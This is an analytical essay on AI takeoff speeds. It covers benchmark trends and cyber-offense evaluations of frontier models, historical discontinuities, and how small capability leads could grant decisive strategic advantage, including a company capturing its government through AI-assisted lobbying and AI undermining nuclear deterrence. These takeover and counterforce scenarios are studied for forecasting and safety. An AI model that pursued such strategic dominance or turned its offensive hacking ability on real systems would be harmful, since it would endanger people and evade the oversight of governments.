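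People who saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were partly right. Anthropic had produced an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and a much stronger version in April. Several comparisons used the early version. Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so they could not separate two very strong models. Newer, harder tests later showed the gap. An index built only from the older benchmarks would have placed the April version close to the trend.

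The benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a known flaw in software. The evidence on finding unknown flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This count is an impact measure, so it can jump because people spend more as well as because models improve. Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for people to search with Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of free software that people had already scanned with several AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

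thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Mythos was no trend break given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that the renewed ability to build larger models effectively was one. This verdict is compatible with Epoch AI's, since one measures progress against inputs and the other against the calendar. For the people whose software is at risk, the calendar matters more. An attacker gains just as much from a bigger model as from a cleverer one.

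The starting point of the comparison also matters. In June, METR (2026) ran the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding about the previous model, Mythos Preview, because METR was looking at software and research work. Mythos Preview was also one of the earlier models by then, so an ordinary improvement on its level would be on trend.

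### Ten years is the wrong bar

Seven months is about a seventeenth of the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts set for reporting a discontinuity. By that standard, neither Mythos Preview nor anything else in recent AI is unusual. At the pace since 2023, ten years of progress on METR's scale is about 28 doublings. A jump that size from a 12-hour horizon would require the next model to have a horizon of about three billion hours, or 1.5 million years of one person's full-time work. Such a jump is hardly conceivable unless the horizon became infinite.

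Measuring jumps in years of progress still works for comparing AI with other technologies, and it shows that Mythos Preview's jump was smaller than the *Great Eastern*'s. But a year of AI progress now contains far more change than a year of shipbuilding progress did, so an enormous step can fall below the threshold for a discontinuity. Comparing a jump with the length of the trend before it would be more informative. The cyber trend was about fifteen months old when Mythos Preview appeared, and the model was ahead of it by nearly half that time. However, fifteen months is hardly the well-established trend that a robust discontinuity requires.

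For practical decisions, the time lost is best compared with the time other people need to respond. If software companies need a year to prepare for models that easily exploit flaws, losing seven months is serious. Losing seven months would hardly matter if they needed twenty years or could do the work in a week.

Anthropic tried to give that time back by restricting the release of Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. Epoch AI thought that if such abilities became widely available, people would probably have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

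How much time a restriction gives defenders depends on the leader's margin over its rivals, not on its distance above the trend. GPT-5.5 was also already above trend. On CyScenarioBench, which counts complete simulated attacks, Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Irregular, which built the test, reports 27% for OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On this one test, OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview with one model and far surpassed it with the next, within eight months of Anthropic's announcement. The restriction gave defenders a head start of months, which they could use only because Anthropic had noticed the jump before releasing the model.

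### From never to always

The same progress on AISI's simulated company networks can be scored in two ways. One network, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts, so the completion rate rose from zero to 30%. When scored by steps, Mythos Preview completed 22 of 32 on average, a clear improvement on the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which already completed 16.

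Both scores can change with the token budget and the version of the model. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so a larger budget would probably have produced more complete attacks. A newer version of the model later finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The earlier version had never finished Cooling Tower. A chart with one point per model name would not show that improvement.

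The starker result in December came from Zero Energy, the hardest of these networks, which GPT-5.6 Sol never got through and both Astra models got through in every completed run. It had stronger security controls than The Last Ones, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). But the models had their safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The result shows only what the models can do against a hardened network that no security team is watching.

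The all-or-nothing score doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding, and with so few runs, the real change may be smaller than it appears. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 76% at 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol made about a dozen attempts, its true rate could have been as high as 22%.

Even that smaller change is large for two models four points apart on the general index. Under Epoch AI's formula, a rise from 22% to 76% over four points implies a slope of about 0.6, roughly three times that of ARC-AGI. One reason is that Zero Energy is a single network with one level of difficulty, so models go from usually failing it to usually passing it over a narrow range of ability. A benchmark with hundreds of questions of varying difficulty spreads its rise over a wider range. The other likely reason is that hacking ability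 improved more than general ability, which the general index understates because it also covers many other skills. The rise from 27% to 59% on CyScenarioBench implies a slope of about 0.34, which is also steeper than ARC-AGI's. Zero Energy exaggerates the improvement in hacking because its difficulty happens to fall between the two models' abilities.

This coincidence is partly by design. AISI built harder networks after models began to solve the old ones, and testers have little use for a network that every model can already break into, so new tests tend to start just beyond what current models can do. Even if progress were perfectly steady, models would go from never passing a test to always passing it within a few releases, on one test after another, and each change would make headlines. A run of such results is poor evidence that progress has become less smooth, though it is good evidence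 that models are crossing thresholds that matter.

### Has progress sped up inside the laboratories?

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that progress on it has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains much of the gain, but cites no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't easily check this.

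The published points can also support a different interpretation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different selections of models. One version shows a single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Another starts the faster line ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, and shows progress 1.69 times as fast as before. dprkay accepts that METR's assessment rules out a jump with no change in rate, and warns that the error bars are wide enough for the pattern to be noise.

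The choice matters a good deal for forecasts. If the old pace was 15 points a year, the index would rise over the next two years by 57 points at 1.9 times that pace, by 49 at 1.63 times, and by 30 if a one-off jump had left the old pace intact. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks for a single date of change. That method can't settle the question if the acceleration was gradual, and the paper notes that real accelerations might be.

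In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that it saw no significant speed-up from AI, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. This explanation is close to thezvi's reading of Mythos. A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

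Anthropic and Google each choose the tests in their own index, and each has a commercial interest in how its progress looks. There is no known way to convert points on one index into points on the other, so comparing them doesn't establish that Anthropic has accelerated and Google has not.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than the models' index scores would predict. At 80% reliability, the predicted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would imply. Some gap is expected, because METR finds that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. But if the gap keeps widening, a horizon that is on trend will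 become a less reliable guide to what the models can contribute at work.

### "On trend" as a safety argument

Assessors now consider whether a model is on trend when they judge its risks before release. According to thezvi's review, Anthropic's model card for Mythos Preview, the document describing its tests and risks, has a section on the capabilities index. When METR assessed Mythos 5, its hardest tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, so the tests alone could not rule out something much more powerful. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly from the fact that the results looked roughly on trend and from a little information provided by Anthropic.

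In this case the trend was supporting evidence for a judgment about what the model could do. The same is true of the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which METR (2026) calls the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" but thinks it unlikely that the model can fully automate AI research. OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for its two Astra models, which AISI says the Zero Energy result supports, also concerns a level of ability, which a model can reach in one jump or through a series of ordinary steps.

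A departure from trend is a useful warning sign because it shows that a laboratory's expectations were wrong and that it should test more before going on. Being on trend is weaker evidence of safety, since a model that is exactly on trend can still be the first to cross a dangerous threshold. Placing a model relative to the trend also gets harder as usable tests run out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

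A laboratory that relied on such a check would also have to decide how often to update the trend line. Suppose it compares each new model's gain with the previous gain and investigates only if the new gain is at least 20% larger. If every gain is 10% larger than the last, no model triggers an investigation, yet after ten releases the gain is 2.6 times as large as when the checks began.

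## How smooth capability can become a sudden change in strategic power

A model can stay exactly on trend and still change who would win a conflict. This is unlikely under Christiano's second premise, that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already bring almost as much military capability. Yudkowsky disputes that premise in his 2021 reply.

### A precursor with 95% of the technology

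Yudkowsky grants that any development is "continuous on some level". An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical at the University of Chicago, it was almost critical, but it produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but those prototypes were not just slightly slower aeroplanes.

He then asks for examples that fit Christiano's premise. One would be a forerunner of Amazon that was built on 95% of the same ideas and is worth a tenth as much today. Another would be a cryptocurrency that used all but one of Bitcoin's ideas, came out a year earlier and handled 10% as many transactions. He can't think of a clear case. In his view, a precursor can have 95% of the technology and far less than 10% of the impact.

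He gives several ways the gap can arise. A small technical addition can greatly improve what a system can do. He thinks this happened with AlphaGo, which contained little that was new to AI but broke the trend in Go. A system may also bring few benefits until it gets past some obstacle. For example, an AI that can drive cars changes little if it isn't allowed on the road. And an AI that improves itself might go from slow to explosive improvement after a small change.

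He uses these scenarios only to show that the inference is invalid. He offers them as possibilities nobody has ruled out and warns readers not to treat any of them as his forecast. Someone who agrees that the inference is invalid can still believe Christiano's conclusion, but needs a separate reason to think that impact rises in step with capability.

The Amazon and Bitcoin examples are harder to interpret than they look. A project with nineteen of twenty essential ideas may achieve much less than 95% of the performance, just as a car with every part except the gearbox can't be driven. Market value and transactions also depend partly on competition. Shoppers go to the best shop, and people use the currency that others use, so a rival that is nearly as good can end up with almost nothing, even while online shopping as a whole improves steadily. Scale also matters, because a start-up can surprise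 its industry and remain tiny compared with the world economy, whereas a project that could dominate the world would have to rival everyone else combined.

A small gap in capability produces a large gap in impact only if impact rises very steeply with capability. Suppose impact grows as capability to the power *m*. If *m* is 1, a system with 95% of the capability of another has 95% of its impact. If *m* is 10, it has about 60%, and if *m* is 45, about 10%. Few ordinary products behave like that last case, which is probably why Christiano's premise sounds natural. Near a real threshold, though, the relationship can be even steeper.

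### More than one neutron for each neutron

Yudkowsky's clearest threshold comes from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If *k* is below 1, a single neutron leads to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

When *k* is 0.999, the total reaches 1,000 neutrons before the reaction dies out. Raising *k* by 0.2%, to 1.001, makes the total grow without limit for as long as *k* stays there.

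He uses this analogy against Christiano's remark that an AI mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. He says the remark may be true, but the mediocre AI might come only a month or an hour earlier. One reader objected that the analogy involves two quantities, the amount of uranium, which sets *k*, and the number of neutrons, which grows out of control. In the simplest models of self-improvement, intelligence is both. The reader suggested fire as a better comparison. Fire also has a threshold, since it either produces enough heat to keep itself going or goes out.

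The example also supports Christiano in two ways. First, anyone who measures the right quantity can see the threshold approaching. The total rises from 10 neutrons at *k* = 0.9 to 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The physicists in Chicago tracked a closely related quantity as they stacked the pile, so they knew roughly when it would go critical. Someone who measured only the power output would have had much less evidence of when that would happen.

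The second is that crossing the threshold doesn't determine how fast growth is afterwards. At *k* = 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 generations. That takes a little over a minute if a generation lasts a tenth of a second, but 58 years if it lasts a month. Christiano expects AI research to pass its own version of criticality well before takeoff, while progress is still slow by human standards. Improvements would then feed further improvements at a pace people could observe and extrapolate. He asks why AI should overtake human researchers only once it doubles its abilities every ten seconds, rather than as soon as it is about as fast as they are. This is a good question for anyone who expects self-improvement to begin at an explosive pace, though it assumes that people use AI for AI research as soon as it is useful.

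### Crossing the Atlantic

In the development of aircraft, two quantities rose fairly steadily while a third, the fastest speed at which a person could cross the Atlantic, jumped. In the records AI Impacts collected, passenger liners held every record from 1841 to 1909 and improved in small steps. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in a modified First World War bomber. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equalled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

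Aeroplanes had become faster gradually. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, close to what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and the crossing requires about 1,600 miles. By 1919 aeroplanes could fly that distance at roughly 120 miles per hour, an average gain of nearly 6 miles per hour each year since 1903. Those gains did not affect the Atlantic record until aeroplanes had enough range to make the crossing, so sixteen years of improvement appeared in the record at once.

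The size of such a jump depends on how far the excluded technology advances before it becomes usable. An aeroplane with long range but low speed would have produced a small jump, or none. A long delay before AI systems can do a strategically important job at all may therefore be a bad sign, because if their speed, cost and number improve in the meantime, they may be far better than people at the job once they can do it.

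The jump over the liners was also much larger than any pilot's lead over his rivals. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for the first crossing, and several competitors prepared to fly once the war was over. A prize draws rivals to the same threshold, so the winner may not be far ahead of the runner-up even when the discontinuity is 351 years. The record did not immediately change how people travelled, because a bomber with a crew of two could not replace a liner.

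### The first intercontinental missile

Until the late 1950s, the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic was by piloted plane. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at around 10,000 knots, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the previous rate. The missile shortened the journey from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

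The missile's speed is uncertain, but it was certainly a large jump over the trend. To be less than 100 years ahead of the trend, the missile would have had to average under 2,314 knots horizontally, and at that speed it would have fallen into the sea long before it got across.

This follows from how a ballistic missile works. Its engines burn for a short time, and it coasts for the rest of the flight like a thrown ball. If we ignore the air and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees with speed *v* travels

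range = *v*² ÷ *g*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A range of 300 kilometres requires about 1.7 kilometres per second, and 2,600 kilometres, roughly the shortest Atlantic crossing, requires about 5. The horizontal part of the second speed is nearly 7,000 knots. Rockets could therefore get steadily faster for years without touching the record for crossing the ocean, and the first one to get across had to break it by an enormous margin.

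Someone who knew this formula and followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump. They could not have predicted it from the record for transatlantic delivery alone, because until 1957 every entry was a ship or an aeroplane. The forecaster had to know which rival technology to watch and what level it had to reach. AI forecasters could realistically do the same where people understand a threshold well, but they are less likely to succeed where nobody knows what level of ability is enough.

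The jump in speed also didn't immediately produce a jump in usable power. According to the website New Space Economy, the R-7 took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch, and its sites were too large to hide from American spy planes. A country retaliating after a surprise attack had to add that preparation to the 24-minute flight, so the missile could be slower than a bomber that was ready to take off. A country striking first could prepare the missile beforehand, which made the R-7 a much larger advance for an attacker than for a defender. The Soviet Union declared it operational in 1959 and soon replaced it with better missiles.

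### What a small edge is worth

Ships and missiles can be measured against the past, but power in a conflict is relative to an opponent. Economists who study conflict often use a simple formula for the chance that side A defeats side B:

chance that A wins = *A*^*m* ÷ (*A*^*m* + *B*^*m*)

*A* and *B* are the strengths of the two sides, and *m* measures how much a difference in strength affects who wins. When *m* is close to zero, the two sides have nearly equal chances of winning, and when it is very large, the stronger side almost always wins.

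| A's advantage in strength | *m* = 1 | *m* = 3 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 54% | 62% |
| 20% | 55% | 63% | 86% |
| 100% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |

A 20% edge raises A's chance of winning a little in the first column and a lot in the last. The chance rises smoothly with A's strength for all of these values, but much faster in some kinds of conflict than in others. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

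Nobody knows the value of *m* for a conflict fought with advanced AI. It is probably higher when one quick engagement decides the outcome and the loser can't recover, and lower in a long war where luck, allies and replacing losses can change the result. It could also differ between hacking, persuasion and conventional fighting. The two sides of the takeoff debate could therefore agree on every capability forecast and still disagree about whether a modest lead is dangerous.

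Strength is also hard to measure well. Kokotajlo has suggested giving countries Elo ratings, as chess players have, with a 400-point lead again meaning odds of about ten to one. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. A commenter replied that a Germany sent back to 1910 would lose the foreign trade and supply lines its forces depended on, and would soon be unable to fight. A country's strength depends partly on its surroundings, which a measure based only on its technology leaves out.

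### Leads in months and leads in ideas

Suppose two sides improve smoothly at the same rate, with one always six months ahead. The leader's advantage depends on how much each side improves in six months. With *m* at 10, the leader wins 54% of the time if strength doubles every 20 years, 67% if it doubles every five years and 97% if it doubles every year.

In a 2019 essay on soft takeoff, Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff. His evidence is the pace of military technology since the industrial revolution. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. In a fight between aeroplanes built 30 years apart, he says, the newer ones could shoot down as many of the older ones as their ammunition allowed. If a 30-year lead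 would have been enough to conquer the world in that era, a takeoff 10 times faster would require a lead of only 3 years, and one 100 times faster would require about 4 months.

Christiano answers that gaining a 12-month lead on everyone else during a takeoff could be as hard as building aircraft 30 years early. If progress is 30 times faster than it was around 1900, both leads contain the same amount of progress. An inventor who wanted to fly in 1873 would have had to do without a light petrol engine and develop alone much of what other industries later supplied. Twelve months sounds like an ordinary lead for a technology company because we are used to the present pace.

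Kokotajlo came to accept a version of this. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. Suppose a project has 100 secret ideas that its rivals lack. If the rivals discover 100 ideas a year, the project is a year ahead, but if they discover 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas put it only about five weeks ahead.

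He compares two identical cars on the ramp to a motorway. If one starts three seconds ahead, it will still be three seconds ahead at full speed, but the distance between them will be larger. This represents projects that each rely on their own discoveries. If nine tenths of the leader's progress comes from public research that everyone can use, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them grows a little, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller. The contest formula depends on the lead divided by the doubling time, and a general acceleration may shorten both.

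How far the lead shrinks depends on whether catching up speeds up along with everything else. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four years after the first American bomb to build its own. Some steps in catching up, such as recruiting spies, building factories and persuading officials, might take nearly as long in a takeoff as they do now. A rival would then fall further behind in capability during the delay. But if AI systems can rediscover an idea from a few hints, the delay could be much shorter than in the past.

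Secrecy would also slow the leader down. Christiano points out that most companies use other people's private innovations by buying products that contain them. A project that refused to trade would lose access to those products, and to the chips and machinery it needed, so a trading rival would progress far faster. Its original investors might also lack the money to keep up with a rapidly growing economy. One commenter on the essay suggested that a company could still trade by selling the use of a system without revealing how it works. Kokotajlo liked the idea and added that a government could tax the whole growing economy to pay for one secret project.

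After his correction, Kokotajlo thought that any takeoff spread among many projects would have a strong automatic force against domination. He still thought that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to dominate. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a company need not fight its government if it can gain control of it, for example by lobbying with AI's help. If that is right, the relevant contest is inside a country, and the leading company may need much less than a majority of the world's resources to win it.

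### Why most thresholds may do less damage

The history of record jumps provides little evidence about a contest in which the opponent improves too. If both sides become ten times stronger, the formula gives the same chance of winning as before. The models that find software flaws for attackers also find them for defenders, which was the idea behind the restricted release of Mythos Preview. This helps as long as defenders get the tools at about the same time and can act on what they find. An attacker needs one working flaw, while a defender may need thousands of organisations to install a repair, so equal access to AI does not guarantee that the balance stays the same.

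Strategic power also draws on many abilities, and AI is unlikely to reach the necessary level in all of them at once. Christiano guessed that AI would be superhuman at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research, though he called those numbers made up. If the abilities arrive at different times, total power can rise steadily even if each one appears suddenly, as with Davidson's share of tasks. Governments would see the first few and could prepare for the others.

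Defenders of the fast view reply that the thresholds may be close together, because humans used one general ability for every science. The modern sciences arose within a few centuries, a very short time in evolutionary terms, and AI that learned to do original science might likewise advance in many fields at once. The argument is more persuasive about learning than about power, because weapons still require materials, factories and tests, which take different amounts of time in different fields. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the thresholds are spread out.

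A valuable threshold also attracts effort before anyone reaches it, as the Atlantic prize did, and buyers may spend much of the gain to reach it early. Christiano adds that new technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace. The first cars were poor substitutes for horses, and people could watch them improve before they took over. He thinks exceptions are rare and occur when a technology's fixed cost is so large that nobody can build a small version first. A critic answered that early cars got little attention until they were suddenly good enough, and that a few rare exceptions could account for much of the total impact. Both could be right about cars, because whether a weak early version provides a warning depends on who is looking at it and whether it does anything at all.

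### Would AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence is a useful test because its threshold is unusually clear. A country with nuclear weapons deters attack as long as enough of them would survive a first strike to inflict terrible damage in return. An attacker would therefore gain almost nothing from being able to destroy or intercept half of them, but would no longer be deterred if it could stop practically all of them.

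In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale considers whether AI could make a counterforce strike, an attack on the other side's nuclear weapons, technically feasible, leaving aside whether any government would order one. Such a strike would need large constellations of satellites to find the weapons, more accurate missiles to destroy them, and defences in space to stop any launched in reply. All of these rely on known technologies that are too expensive or too slow to deploy on the necessary scale. AI could automate most of the research, design and preparation for mass production, cutting unit costs by a factor of ten or more. pimpale thinks only the United States and China could plausibly attempt it.

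The proposed route therefore needs no new physics and no sudden invention, only a continuing fall in cost. What this would do to deterrence can be worked out for an invented country with 400 nuclear weapons, if each weapon's fate is independent of the others:

| Destroyed before launch | Intercepted after launch | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 40 | Practically zero |
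| 99% | 0% | 4 | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.04 | 96% |

Pimpale also observes that missile defence makes up for an imperfect first strike. Between the second row and the last, the attacker goes from almost certain retaliation to a good chance of none, with no jump in any of the technologies. As with a task of many steps, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% means cutting the failure rate about 22-fold. Here the failure rate is the share of weapons that get through. If AI-driven research and production halved that share every month instead of every year, the change would take four and a half months, far too little time for most countries to redesign their forces.

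The threshold also depends on the size of the opponent's arsenal. If each weapon has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, an attacker has a 95% chance of escaping retaliation from a country with 50 weapons, 67% from one with 400, and only 2% from one with 4,000. Countries with small arsenals would lose their deterrent first, which would give the others some warning. We would expect this kind of intermediate stage if Christiano's premise is right.

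The table makes an attack look easier than it would be, because the fates of real weapons are not independent. One submarine the satellites failed to find could carry many warheads, and one unexpected decoy could defeat every interceptor at once. The attacker would get a single attempt and could never test the whole system against a real opponent beforehand. Even a 96% chance of success leaves a 4% chance of losing one or more cities. A cautious government might require far better odds than it could ever confirm.

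Defenders would respond too, perhaps by building more warheads, moving them more often, adding decoys or preparing to launch as soon as they detected an attack. If a defender doubled its arsenal each time the attacker halved the share that got through, the average number of warheads arriving would stay the same. The outcome then depends on which side's costs fall faster, and AI could make decoys and mobile launchers cheaper just as it makes satellites cheaper. A defender without comparable AI or industry would have trouble keeping up.

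The case for a sudden loss of deterrence is therefore coherent, but it remains a projection. pimpale's argument depends on AI lowering the cost of physical systems as well as design work. Building thousands of satellites and putting them in orbit would take time and be hard to hide, so other countries would have a chance to respond. The warning could also make them act early. A government that expected to lose its deterrent in two years might threaten war, attack the satellites or sabotage the rival's AI projects while it still could. As a result, the strategic situation could change abruptly before anyone had crossed the technical threshold.
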